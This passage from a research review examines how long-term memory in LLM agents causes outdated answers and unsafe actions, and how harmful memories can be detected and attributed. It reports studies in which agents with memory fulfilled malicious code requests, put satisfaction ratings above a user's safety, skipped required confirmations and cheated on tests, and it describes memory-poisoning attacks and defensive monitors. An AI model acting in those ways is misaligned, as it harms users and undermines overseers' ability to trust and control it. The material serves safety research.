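| Overwrite an existing record that is similar enough | 85.9% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Overwrite an existing record about the same named subject | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

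Putting the newer record first doubled the search score but made the answers worse when the prompt had no dates. Position seems to be the reason, because reversing the order of the records moved this method from 22.9 points below plain similarity ranking to 13.9 points above it. Qwen may have favoured the last record, as in a recency effect, or treated the list as if it were in date order. Overwriting the older record avoids the problem because only the newer one remains.

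Showing dates did almost as well as the best overwriting method and added very little overhead. But these prompts held only five records, and most facts had two versions, whereas models failed in other tests after hundreds of updates. The dates also have to be right. When *StaleBench* shuffled them, ranking by date fell from 92.5% to 48.4%, while overwriting was unaffected. Overwriting relies instead on the order in which records arrive. When *StaleBench* shuffled that order, overwriting by name fell from 97.2% to 47.2%, and ranking by date was unaffected.

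Overwriting also requires the system to recognise that two records are versions of one fact, and similarity is a poor guide to this. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) found that contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original statement (0.81) than restatements were (0.80). A contradiction can alter less of a sentence than rewording does, as when a port number changes from 8000 to 8080.

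Matching names works better, but only while the names stay the same. When later statements in *StaleBench* used short forms, such as a surname alone, overwriting by exact name fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. A program that matched short forms to full names, both when storing records and when reading the question, reached 83.1%, but it had a list of exactly the people the questions would be about and did worse with a longer list.

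Matching can also be too broad. Overwriting by name suited *StaleBench* because almost every subject had only one fact. In a library of memories about a single subject, *TASK Memory* (2026) found that a simple matching rule wrongly retired 47% of them. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a system that filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then replaced it when the user caught a cold. No later search can recover a true record lost this way. To limit such damage, *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* (Inhar, 2026) argues for dividing memory into modules, so that an update affects only the questions that draw on the module it changed.

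A language model can decide which records to delete, but how well this works depends on the model. *StaleBench* rebuilt ERASE, a method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes the stored records closest to each new one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, 98.0% of the final answers were correct. Qwen2.5-14B deleted facts about people the new record did not mention, and the search then found no version of 13.3% of facts.

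### Keeping old versions but marking them

Deleting the old rule, even correctly, leaves the office assistant unable to say which rule applied in January. It also makes mistakes hard to undo. In an example from *MoM* (2026), a client's budget rises from $30,000 to $50,000, and the client later says the increase was an error. To restore the right figure, the agent needs the old record and a link showing that the $50,000 figure replaced it.

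Several systems therefore keep replaced records but stop them from competing with current ones. Yadav's MemStrata stores a fact as a subject, a relation and a value. When a new record has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system closes the old one and leaves it out of later searches. In four small tests by its developer, a model that had to answer gave outdated answers to 15% to 40% of questions with ordinary dense search and 0% to 3% with MemStrata. The test sentences followed fixed patterns that made it easy to identify subjects and relations, which is the hard part with real emails.

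*TASK Memory* shows that linking the versions of a fact can greatly reduce outdated answers. Without links, one configuration with the model Qwen3-8B gave an outdated value for 53.3% of revised facts and the current value for 33.3%. With links that the system made itself, it gave an outdated value for 8.7% and the current value for 79.3%. Perfect links raised the share of current values to 86.0%, so most of the errors that remained with the system's own links had other causes.

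Whether to hide an old value can depend on the question. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) keep every observation in an archive and build a fresh set of records for each question. The records leave out replaced values if the question is about the present, but can include them if it is about the past. When they turned off the step that hides replaced values, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores fell by 23 to 33 points on three tests.

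*TEM* (2026) addresses a failure that ranking by date cannot catch. If a search returns the June rule but misses the September one, the June rule is the newest in the prompt and looks current. *TEM* compares all the versions in the store before choosing any for the prompt, so the June rule is labeled historical when the agent sees it. The agent may still not know the right recipient, but it has a reason not to use the auditor's address. The label depends on when each record entered the store, and the method does not settle conflicts within a single session.

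The way a prompt presents old versions of a record also affects accuracy. In *Ground Truth First*, agents answered 72 of 81 questions about past values correctly when the prompt listed replaced versions as separate records, and 79 when the current record mentioned the earlier value in its own text, as in "customer files go to the legal team, and before September they went to the auditor".

Marking outdated facts as invalid does not help if the search ignores the marks. In *StaleBench*, Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a network, marked the old version as invalid in 157 of 179 replacements. Its default search ignored these marks and ranked the current version first for only 34.7% of questions. Ranking valid records first raised that figure to 83.3% and the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

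Indirect changes need a wider check when a record arrives, because the record they make outdated may be about something else. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that looks for old records a change might affect and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. On questions that assumed an old fact was still true, it scored more than 75% when the change was to the same attribute and 75% when it was to a different attribute. On requests that depended on a change without mentioning it, it scored 32% and 43% respectively. An agent with this kind of memory could correct a user who still believes that the auditor receives customer files, yet fail to apply a less obvious change when the user just asks it to do a task.

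## How to measure whether accumulated memory makes an agent less safe

A wrong answer about who gets customer files becomes a safety problem when the agent acts on it and sends a file to someone who should not see it. An investigator might run the office assistant for a year and count such failures each month to see whether they become more common as memory grows. The count would show a trend, but memory might not be its cause.

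### Why a rising count can mislead

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 emails from the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron, dated January 2000 to August 2001. A second LLM flagged unsafe responses, such as leaks of private information or promises the agent had no authority to make. The running total of violations rose as the agent's memory filled up, but it also rose for an agent with no memory. The emails became more frequent and more sensitive as Enron approached its 2001 bankruptcy, which gave both agents more chances to respond unsafely.

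A running total of violations can never fall, so a rising line is weak evidence that an agent is becoming less safe. Agents with memory ended up with more violations than the one without, which suggests that memory added risk on these emails. This does not show that the risk grows with the size of the memory, because later emails may have contained more requests for information that a memory can reveal.

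### Frozen memories and fixed requests

The remedy is to change the memory while keeping the requests the same. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this in five steps.

1. **Build the memory.** They reset the agent and replayed the first part of a stream of messages, for example the first 200.
2. **Freeze it.** The agent could read this snapshot of its memory but not add to it. Otherwise its answer to one test request would be in memory for the next.
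3. **Send the probes.** The agent answered a fixed set of 40 test requests, called probes.
4. **Repeat without memory.** The same model answered the same probes with the same settings but no retrieved text.
5. **Trace the cause.** For each unsafe answer, they looked for matching content in the records the agent had retrieved.

They then started again with 200 more messages in the memory. Because the probes never changed, different requests could not have caused a rise in violations.

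A memory-induced violation is an answer that is unsafe with memory, has a safe counterpart without memory, and contains unsafe content that comes from a retrieved record. After ℓ messages,

violation rate(ℓ) = probes with a memory-induced violation / all probes

Suppose a probe asks the office assistant to send a customer file "to whoever should have it". Without memory, the agent doesn't have the rule and will probably ask. The probe counts towards the rate if the agent, when run with memory, sends the file to the auditor and the June rule is in its prompt.

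The rate includes only the harm that memory adds. If memory makes 6 of the 40 answers unsafe and 6 others safe, the rate is 15%, even though the total number of unsafe answers has not changed. Memory can also make an agent much safer. In preliminary tests in *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, a robot planner that stored past violations and used them to block similar commands had a safety rate of 94%, compared with 52% without this memory. Investigators should therefore report changes in both directions.

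Chance can also produce a mismatched pair. If a model's answers vary from run to run and 20% of them are unsafe whether or not it has memory, then 16% of pairs (0.2 × 0.8) will be unsafe only with memory. Tracing the content should remove many of these cases, and running each pair several times would show how many remain.

Removing the whole memory takes out harmless text along with the harmful records. *Memory Contagion* (2026) uses a closer control, comparing an agent that retrieves from a biased store with one that retrieves from a clean store. It measures the distance between the two agents' behaviour scores, then uses a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar measure, counterfactual memory regret, which compares how well an agent does later tasks with a clean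 memory and with an edited one.

### Eight ways to organise a memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and two artificial streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. The simplest designs kept either every message or only the latest ones, while others searched by meaning, wrote summaries or arranged records in a tree.

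| Memory | Violation rate as messages accumulated |
|---|---|
| Designs that search widely through the past, artificial streams | Rose to about 0.3–0.5 |
| Short-term memory, artificial streams | Stayed flat, often at 0.1–0.2 |
| Enron mailboxes | Rose in the same way but to lower levels, with rates of 0.05–0.15 |

The researchers chose the probes from ordinary requests that had already led at least one design to a violation in a pilot run, so these rates are higher than a company should expect in daily use. If the pilot used well-filled memories, this choice could also have exaggerated the rise. A random set of requests gave lower rates with the same upward trend, which is better evidence that the rise is real. Each rate is also imprecise. With 40 probes, a rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%.

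Short-term memory keeps a fixed number of the latest messages, so it soon stops growing. Its flat line is what one would expect if memory size matters, and it shows that the method does not produce a rise in every design. But an office assistant with this memory would lose the September rule after a few more messages, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues did not measure how useful each design was. Restricting memory can make an agent less useful. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites a test in which a stricter recall policy reduced leaks but also led the agent to share less of the information it was allowed to share.

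Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the differences between designs to how widely each searches and how often it retrieves summaries. In one of their examples, two emails listed severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The memory summarised these as a range for European staff, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000, which was in neither email.

Comparing the designs gives weaker support for the point about summaries. The researchers name *Generative Agents* as a design that often retrieves summaries, but they score it 0.15 on a scale where 1 means mostly summaries. Long-term memory, another design with a steep rise, retrieves no summaries. Wide search fits the results better, although the eight designs differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

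Some of the violations look like proactive interference. In one Enron thread, an email corrected the postcode in a company's address, but the agent replied with the old postcode from its memory. The correction was in the prompt, so this failure happened in the use stage. In another case, the agent told a student close to graduation that she had 75 credits left, apparently after subtracting a different student's 45 credits from 120. This error is closer to the false combinations found in fan tests. The paper does not report how many violations involved outdated facts, so it is unclear how much proactive interference contributed to the rising rates.

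### How often the judge was wrong

A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers and agreed with the automated labels for memory-induced violations 91% of the time. Most of that agreement was on safe answers. When the automated method reported a memory-induced violation, the annotator confirmed it only half the time.

| Stream | Reported memory-induced violations | Confirmed by the annotator |
|---|---|---|
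| Medical practice | 93 | 58 (62%) |
| University registrar | 59 | 17 (29%) |
| Enron | 9 | 6 (67%) |

The method caught every case the annotator found, so the published rates are upper bounds. If the same shares held throughout, a reported rate of 0.40 would fall to about 0.25 for the medical practice and 0.12 for the registrar.

The judge raised many false alarms by treating standard office work as a violation, and others by mistaking a person's own information for someone else's. One example that the paper presents as a real breach of confidentiality resembles the second mistake, because the agent gave a student the code of a course that the student appears to have mentioned earlier.

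Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rates equally at every memory size and so cannot create a trend, but one of their examples gives reason to doubt this. The agent had retrieved the lab results of a patient named Thomas Davis, and the judge flagged its answer for revealing them, although the answer never mentioned him. That false alarm could not have happened before his records were in memory. As a memory grows, the agent may retrieve more material that triggers such false alarms. Checking the judge separately at each memory size would show whether they increase.

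### Storage order is not prompt order

The rise might depend on the order in which messages arrived as well as their number. To test this, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the messages before storing them, first in blocks of 50 and then individually. The upward trend stayed largely intact when they shuffled blocks and persisted when they shuffled single messages, although in the latter case the rate for MemTree, the tree-shaped memory, fell substantially. They conclude that the accumulated content matters more than its order.

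This test shuffles the order in which messages are stored, which affects each memory design differently. Long-term memory ranks records only by their similarity to the request, so if the store holds the same messages, it retrieves the same records in the same order. The model then receives an identical prompt, and its behaviour should not change. Short-term memory keeps only the last few messages, so shuffling replaces its contents entirely. MemTree groups new messages with earlier ones as they arrive, so shuffling can change the summaries it writes.

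The result is weak evidence about primacy or recency effects in the model, because the shuffling did not control where a harmful record appeared in the prompt.

A larger memory also contains more information that an agent could leak. An agent cannot leak a patient's diagnosis before it has stored one, and the registrar stream includes students with similar names throughout by design. More violations after 4,000 messages could therefore result from having more risky records, even if those records don't interfere with each other. To separate this effect from interference, an investigator has to keep the harmful record the same and add only harmless ones.

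### Harmless filler and tool-using agents

Al-Tawaha and colleagues came close to this design with OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms where agents can use a computer's files and command line and keep their memory in plain text files. In each of 20 probes, the agent had a note it had written describing a workflow, such as how to run a health check on a service. Following the note carelessly could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers kept the note the same and added 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations to the memory.

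The researchers planted unique strings in place of real credentials and searched for them in the agent's answer, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls. Because this check doesn't use an LLM judge, a judge's false alarms cannot explain the trend.

Violations increased with the amount of filler in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. No agent warned that the workflow was unsafe. Since the harmful note stayed the same, this test gives better evidence than the email tests did that harmless memories can make an existing risk worse.

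The size of the effect is much less certain. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw (2 of the 20 probes) and reached 0.30 on SecLaw (6 of the 20).

| Violations | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3%–30% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15%–52% |

Using the same probes on both platforms makes the comparison somewhat stronger than these intervals suggest. In the case most favourable to finding a difference, the two probes that failed on OpenClaw also failed on SecLaw, and four more failed only on SecLaw. Even then, if each of those four had been equally likely to fail on either platform alone, all four would fail on the same platform 12.5% of the time. The data therefore don't establish a difference between the platforms. The rise in all seven combinations is more convincing, but the combinations share probes and filler, so they are not seven independent results.

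Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose two causes. In attention dilution, a longer memory weakens the influence of safety instructions. In context normalisation, repeated talk of configurations and services makes handling credentials seem routine. Their filler made the memory longer and was full of such talk, so the two causes can't be separated in their results. A direct test would compare filler about credentials with an equal length of filler about an unrelated topic, such as holiday bookings. If dilution is the cause, both kinds should increase violations, and if normalisation is the cause, the credential filler should increase them more.

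### A warning before the agent answers

A memory-induced violation requires a risky record in the prompt, so a monitor can look for one before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people, details and context of a request with those of each retrieved record. It also uses the records' age and similarity scores. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect records, answer without memory or send the request for review.

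Recall is the share of violations that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The paper reports recall and F1, a score that combines the two, from which precision follows:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

| Stream | Recall | F1 | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice | 0.970 | 0.692 | about 0.54 |
| University registrar | 0.984 | 0.573 | about 0.40 |

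The implied figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs. The monitor had the best F1 of the seven compared, including two that used American rules on medical or student privacy. But nearly half of its warnings for the medical practice and about 60% of those for the registrar were wrong.

In ordinary use, a larger share of the monitor's warnings would be false. Suppose that 30% of the medical test cases were violations. Precision of 0.54 and recall of 0.97 would then mean that the monitor flagged about 35% of the safe cases. At that rate, in 10,000 ordinary requests with 100 violations, it would catch 97 of the violations and raise about 3,500 false alarms. This would be practical if each warning led to a quick automatic check, but not if a person had to review every flagged request.

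These scores also measure agreement with the automated labels, so some of the violations counted as caught by the monitor were probably the judge's mistakes. The experiments did not test whether acting on the warnings made the agents safer or how much useful memory they would lose.

### Agents that learn from what worked

Some agents store lessons from completed tasks to do better on later ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether storing these lessons makes agents less safe. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and saved the strategies it developed. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the saved strategies.

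| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Software problems solved | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Malicious requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The memory made the agent better at its work and much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The saved strategies came from ordinary software repair and contained no attack on the agent. However, only the prompt with memory told the model to use past strategies to complete the current task, so some of the change could come from that instruction. Giving the model the same instruction with an empty or irrelevant memory would show how much.

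The wording of the prompt matters. When Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and fulfilled requests fell to 13.1%. The agent still solved 60% of the software problems, so the warning did not measurably reduce its performance in that small test. However, the warning recovered only part of the lost safety.

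The researchers also found that an agent can learn from its memory to put a good rating ahead of the user's interests. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each memory contained three past successes and three failures, along with each action's success rate. In the published customer-service and medical prompts, success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90.

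In one case, a user wrote that they had been shot in the chest. The memory recorded a 99% success rate for reassurance and 1% for sending people to an emergency department, because past users had complained about false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised the user to rest and breathe deeply, and cited those figures as its reason. In another case, a customer asked about the exchange policy and the agent issued a full refund.

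The table shows how many responses human judges considered unsafe in one run, with ten cases of each kind.

| Field | All seven models, out of 70 | GPT-5, out of 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 64 | 8 | 10 |
| Sales | 55 | 0 | 10 |
| Medicine | 49 | 5 | 10 |
| Finance | 23 | 0 | 10 |

The paper puts the unsafe rate above 60% for leading models including GPT-5, but GPT-5's total here is 13 of 40, or about 33%. The seven models average 68%. Shao and colleagues suggest that medicine and finance trigger the models' safety training more strongly because the stakes are higher. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in finance and ten in customer service, which fits that explanation.

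Without memory, every model had an unsafe rate of zero. This is a useful control because the prompt set the same satisfaction target and said only that there was no memory yet, so the target alone did not produce the behaviour. But the LLM judge's published question was whether memory had influenced the agent and led it to an inappropriate decision. If the judge received that question for answers without memory, it could hardly have said yes. The researchers also did not test the same memories without the satisfaction target, so the results do not show what the memories would do on their own.

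### From written memories to accumulated ones

The researchers wrote the misleading memories for those 40 cases, so the unsafe rates show how a skewed memory can affect an agent's safety but not how often such a memory develops. In a separate simulation, Shao and colleagues let a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B build its own memory over 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds.

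The agent's safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent refunded a customer without good reason, received a high rating, and then began to favour refunds. Testing only at round 50 would have missed the problem. But this was one simulation with ten test requests, and the researchers identified the refund from logs without testing whether the agent recovered once it was removed. The evaluator's instructions printed in the paper are for a drone salesperson and reward only lies about the product, so it is unclear how the simulated customers rated refunds.

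Other results suggest that memories can be harmful even without misleading ratings. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to stored examples that reinforce acting over refusing. Safety declined less when the agents also stored experience of refusing.

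*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with notes the models had written themselves. During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, a user told the agent it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this, and the researchers loaded the note into a new session where acting without confirmation could do serious harm.

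Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of cases. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. With the original conversation instead of the notes, the rates were usually lower, ranging from 10% to 60% across the two models. The harm therefore came partly from how the agent recorded the conversation and partly from how it applied an accurate record to a new situation.

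Each of these sessions began with a single memory, which the system loaded without a search. The experiment shows that one harmless request can have a large effect on a recent model, but it does not test whether the effect grows as the memory store grows. In another experiment, agents kept a note while repairing outdated software tests over ten sessions. On a benchmark where passing the tests requires breaking the specification, the note raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed.

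## How to predict and check which memory drives an unsafe action

In October the office assistant sends a customer file to the outside auditor. Its prompt contained the June rule, the September rule and a recent email that quotes the June rule. The June rule's presence does not prove that it caused the mistake, because the email alone may have been enough, or the agent may have guessed. To find the cause, an investigator has to change the memory and run the request again.

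### Removing one memory at a time

A memory's influence is the change in the chance of an unsafe action when the investigator removes that memory and nothing else:

influence = P(unsafe with all the memories) − P(unsafe without this one)

If the agent sends the file to the wrong team in 80% of runs with all three records and in 30% of runs without the June rule, the June rule's influence is 50 percentage points. The September rule's influence should be negative, because removing it makes mistakes more likely.

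Both probabilities have to come from new runs. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looks for harmful records that an attacker has planted in an agent's memory. It removes one record, runs the request again, and subtracts the harm in the new run from the harm in the original incident. But if an agent misbehaves in only 20% of runs, a rerun will be safe 80% of the time even with no record removed, so every record will seem influential. Ranking the records reduces this problem because the error raises all their scores by the same amount. Rerunning the unchanged prompt to get the baseline removes the problem.

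The result also depends on whether the investigator removes the record from the store or only from the prompt. Tan and colleagues remove it from the store, so the search may fetch another record in its place. This measures what would happen if the company deleted the record. Removing it only from the prompt measures its effect on the model, but also shortens the prompt and moves the other records. Replacing it with a neutral record of the same length avoids both changes.

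### When two memories do the same harm

Suppose that either the June rule or the email quoting it is enough to make the agent choose the auditor in 80% of runs, and that the rate is 10% with neither. Removing only one of them leaves the other, so the rate stays at 80%. Measured this way, each record has an influence of zero, although together they cause most of the mistakes.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging each memory's effect over every order in which the memories could enter the prompt. Whichever of the June rule and the email enters first raises the rate by 70 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 35 points.

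The table compares this case with one in which the agent acts unsafely only when it has both memories, such as a note to use "the usual outside firm" and a contact card with that firm's address.

| | Either memory is enough | Both memories are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe with neither | 10% | 10% |
| Unsafe with only one | 80% | 10% |
| Unsafe with both | 80% | 80% |
| Influence of each by single removal | 0 points | 70 points |
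| Shapley value of each | 35 points | 35 points |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, but the remedies differ. The company has to remove both memories in the first case and only one in the second. An interaction score distinguishes them:

interaction = P(both) − P(first only) − P(second only) + P(neither)

It comes to −70 points when either memory is enough and +70 when both are needed.

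Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, proved the result for duplicates and tested its practical effect. They inserted false memories into long conversations and tried to identify them from their effect on an agent's answers. When a single false memory caused the error, they found 68.3% of the false memories by removing memories one at a time. When two false memories were each enough to cause the error, they found 12.3% this way and 83.2% by estimating Shapley values. Their published overall figure for the Shapley method, 85.9%, is slightly higher than the average of their results by type, about 84%, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. They measured whether the agent's answers were correct, not whether they were safe.

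Shapley values can also hide harm when a memory has many copies. If five copies share a harm of 20 points, each gets 4, below the five-point cutoff that Yang and colleagues used to call a memory harmful. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) avoids dividing the credit by counting identical copies in one prompt as a single source.

Removing all the copies together is a more direct test. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, did this with long documents that stated the same fact in several places. Of 32 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly, it still answered 93.8% correctly after they hid the place marked as the source, but only 53.1% after they hid every known copy. So about 41% of the answers depended on the fact but not on any one copy of it.

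Even this test does not show which copy the model used. Equal Shapley values for the June rule and the email divide responsibility evenly between them, but the model may have used only one.

Copies may also be hard to recognise. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), errors survive through a cycle in which an agent draws a rule from its experience, acts on it and draws a new rule from the result. If the office assistant has written "the auditor handles customer files" in its own notes, deleting the June rule will leave the mistake in place, so the investigator also has to remove the notes that came from the rule.

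### What an ordinary log leaves open

If the search always fetches the same number of records, a company cannot replace these reruns by studying its agent's log, which lists the records fetched for each request and what the agent did. Behnam (2026) proved in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that such a log cannot determine any memory's contribution under this condition.

If the search always fetches three records, a log can't show how much the records add to the agent's rate of unsafe actions. Suppose 25% of actions are unsafe. The agent might be unsafe 10% of the time without memory, with each record adding 5 points, or it might be unsafe 25% of the time without memory, with the records adding nothing. Both explanations predict 25% for every request, so a longer log won't separate them. A log can still show that one record is worse than another, unless the search always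 fetches the two together.

The remedy is to vary how many memories the search fetches and to include some relevant ones that it seldom picks. On one set of questions, this raised the share of memories with a measurable contribution from 0.1% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Behnam measured contributions to success, but the same algebra applies to unsafe actions.

### Predicting a memory's effect before the agent acts

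Testing every memory before every action would be slow, so in *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the tests in advance and trained a small model to predict their results.

For each test, they restored an agent to its state just before an action and let it continue twice. One continuation used the original memories. In the other, an LLM had rewritten one memory to take out suspected harmful instructions and keep the useful content. The researchers then recorded whether the rewriting had any of four effects:

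- it changed the agent's next action
- it stopped an attack that had succeeded
- it stopped a violation of policy
- it let the agent complete a task that it had failed

They ran each comparison three times and kept the majority result for each effect. Chance could still affect the result with only three runs, although using the same random seed for both continuations should reduce its influence.

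The trained model estimates the probability of each of the four effects from the task, the agent's history and the memories, and uses the highest probability as the memory's risk. It learned from interventions, whereas the retrieval-time monitor of Al-Tawaha and colleagues learned from labels on finished answers. The table shows how many harmful memories the model detected in three collections of attacks while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. The agent was GPT-5.6 Luna.

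| Test collection | Harmful share of memories | Caught by Claude Opus 5 | Caught by DriftGuard | Share of DriftGuard's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53.2% | 66.8% | about 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% | about 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 39.8% | 55.2% | about 19% |

The last column can be derived from the others. Most flags were false alarms because harmful memories were rare, but a false alarm does little harm if the system only rewrites the memory and keeps its useful content.

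As a defence, DriftGuard rewrote every memory above a risk threshold before the agent acted. Across three benchmarks and three kinds of attack, this cut the attack success rate from 20–77% to 3–6%. The agents also completed more tasks, and the defence added about 1.5 seconds to each. The main comparisons did not include rewriting the same number of memories at random, so they don't show how much of the protection came from choosing the right ones.

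The risk depended on the agent's situation as well as the memory. On AgentPoison, the risk model's main accuracy score fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when its input left out the agent's earlier steps, and to 0.39 when it included those steps in scrambled order. A memory that is harmless in one task may be dangerous in another, so a company cannot give each record a permanent risk score.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions. If the June rule and the email are each enough to cause the unsafe action, rewriting only one will have no effect, and the risk model will learn to treat both as harmless. Their tests also used memories that attackers had planted, whereas the June rule contains no malicious instruction and was correct when the agent stored it. The results therefore do not show how well DriftGuard would detect the June rule.

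### Which memories mislead agents

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. In one part, the models gave advice on subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and in the other they carried out office and online tasks. The table shows the share of unsafe responses in the first round for the models that the researchers also ran without memory.

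| Model | Advice, no memory | Advice, with memory | Tasks, no memory | Tasks, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | not reported | 74.7% |

Memory made advice much less safe. It had almost no overall effect on tasks for the two models tested with and without memory, which already acted unsafely without it. The high rates of unsafe task behavior with memory are therefore not evidence that the memories caused it. The rates for advice also need careful interpretation, because an answer counted as unsafe even if it only failed to warn about the risk.

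Xie and colleagues read the unsafe advice and found four patterns in how memories had misled the models.

- **Vivid anecdotes.** A memory that coffee had relieved someone's migraine could outweigh general medical guidance.
- **Normalised violations.** Memories presented a risky practice as common, such as driving in the emergency lane at rush hour.
- **Success-only records.** Memories described gains from investing borrowed money and left out the losses.
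- **Reused explanations.** One memory credited an older person's injury-free exercise to a youthful mindset, and the model repeated this as if it were a general rule.

These patterns suggest possible causes, but the researchers did not vary them one at a time. A direct test would give the model the same information once as an anecdote and once as a plain statement.

They did vary the feedback. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe answers that cost time or money, and the agent stored these reactions. On the advice questions, the nine models averaged 76.2% unsafe answers in the first round with or without this feedback. By the third round, the average was 85.5% with it and 75.2% without it. Past approval made unsafe advice more common, as it did for the customer-service agents that Shao and colleagues tested.

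### Agents that repeat what they did before

An agent may also repeat a past action that received no praise. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions about medical records, plan a car's path or detect attacks on a network. Each agent stored completed tasks and fetched similar ones as examples. The more a new task resembled the stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

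Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied. An investigator could test for copying by keeping the stored task and changing only its stored answer. The effect of storing different experiences gives some further evidence. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent got right.

| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
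|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Those and every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those and correctly completed tasks | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, while all three improved when they stored only correct work. We would expect this if agents copy mistakes as readily as successes. Removing bad examples may also have left more room for good ones, which would help even an agent that did not copy closely.

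A correct record can also mislead. In the 2026 version of the study, Xiong and colleagues report that some apparently correct past work was of little use as an example, or even harmful. For instance, the office assistant's record shows that it correctly sent a file to the auditor in July. October's task looks just like July's, but following that record now would be a breach.

An agent may follow its memory after working out the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent in whose memories a weekly total was always doubled on Tuesdays. When asked only for the total, the agent recognised that the answer was 61 but still gave 122. A better search or a clearer record of the facts may not help in such a case.

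### A few memories may do most of the harm

Most memories in a prompt seem to make no difference to any one action. *MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added or removed single memories 1,041 times while an agent worked on simulated household tasks, and the result did not change in 86.9% of cases. Some of these memories may have had duplicates, which would hide their influence. Memories helped about six times as much just after the agent had failed at something as at other times.

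*When Memories Collide* reports that harmful effects are similarly concentrated, with interference coming mostly from a minority of memories, as theories of associative memory predict. Its experiments moved an agent from one subject area to another, where memories that had once helped could get in the way. A method that tracked how much each memory interfered and limited the worst ones had the highest accuracy under heavy memory load. In follow-up tests on a different model, this tracking mattered more than the method's other main feature, encoding memories so that they overlap less.

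If unsafe actions follow the same pattern, a company could concentrate on a few records. But the study measured accuracy, not unsafe actions, and tracking identifies a troublesome record only after it has interfered. To prevent the interference, the company would need to recognize such records by a feature it can see beforehand.

### Which record each predictor picks out

Suppose the October prompt contains all four rules on customer files in the order March, September, June, January. The table shows which record each predictor would identify as the cause of a misdirected file and how good the evidence for that predictor is. "Tested directly" means that researchers changed the feature and measured the outcome. "Inferred" means that they saw unsafe cases that fit the predictor but did not isolate the feature. "Untested" means that the evidence so far concerns only accuracy.

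| Predictor | Record it points to | Link to wrong answers | Link to unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primacy | March (marketing), which comes first | Tested directly | Untested |
| Recency | January (sales), which comes last | Tested directly | Untested |
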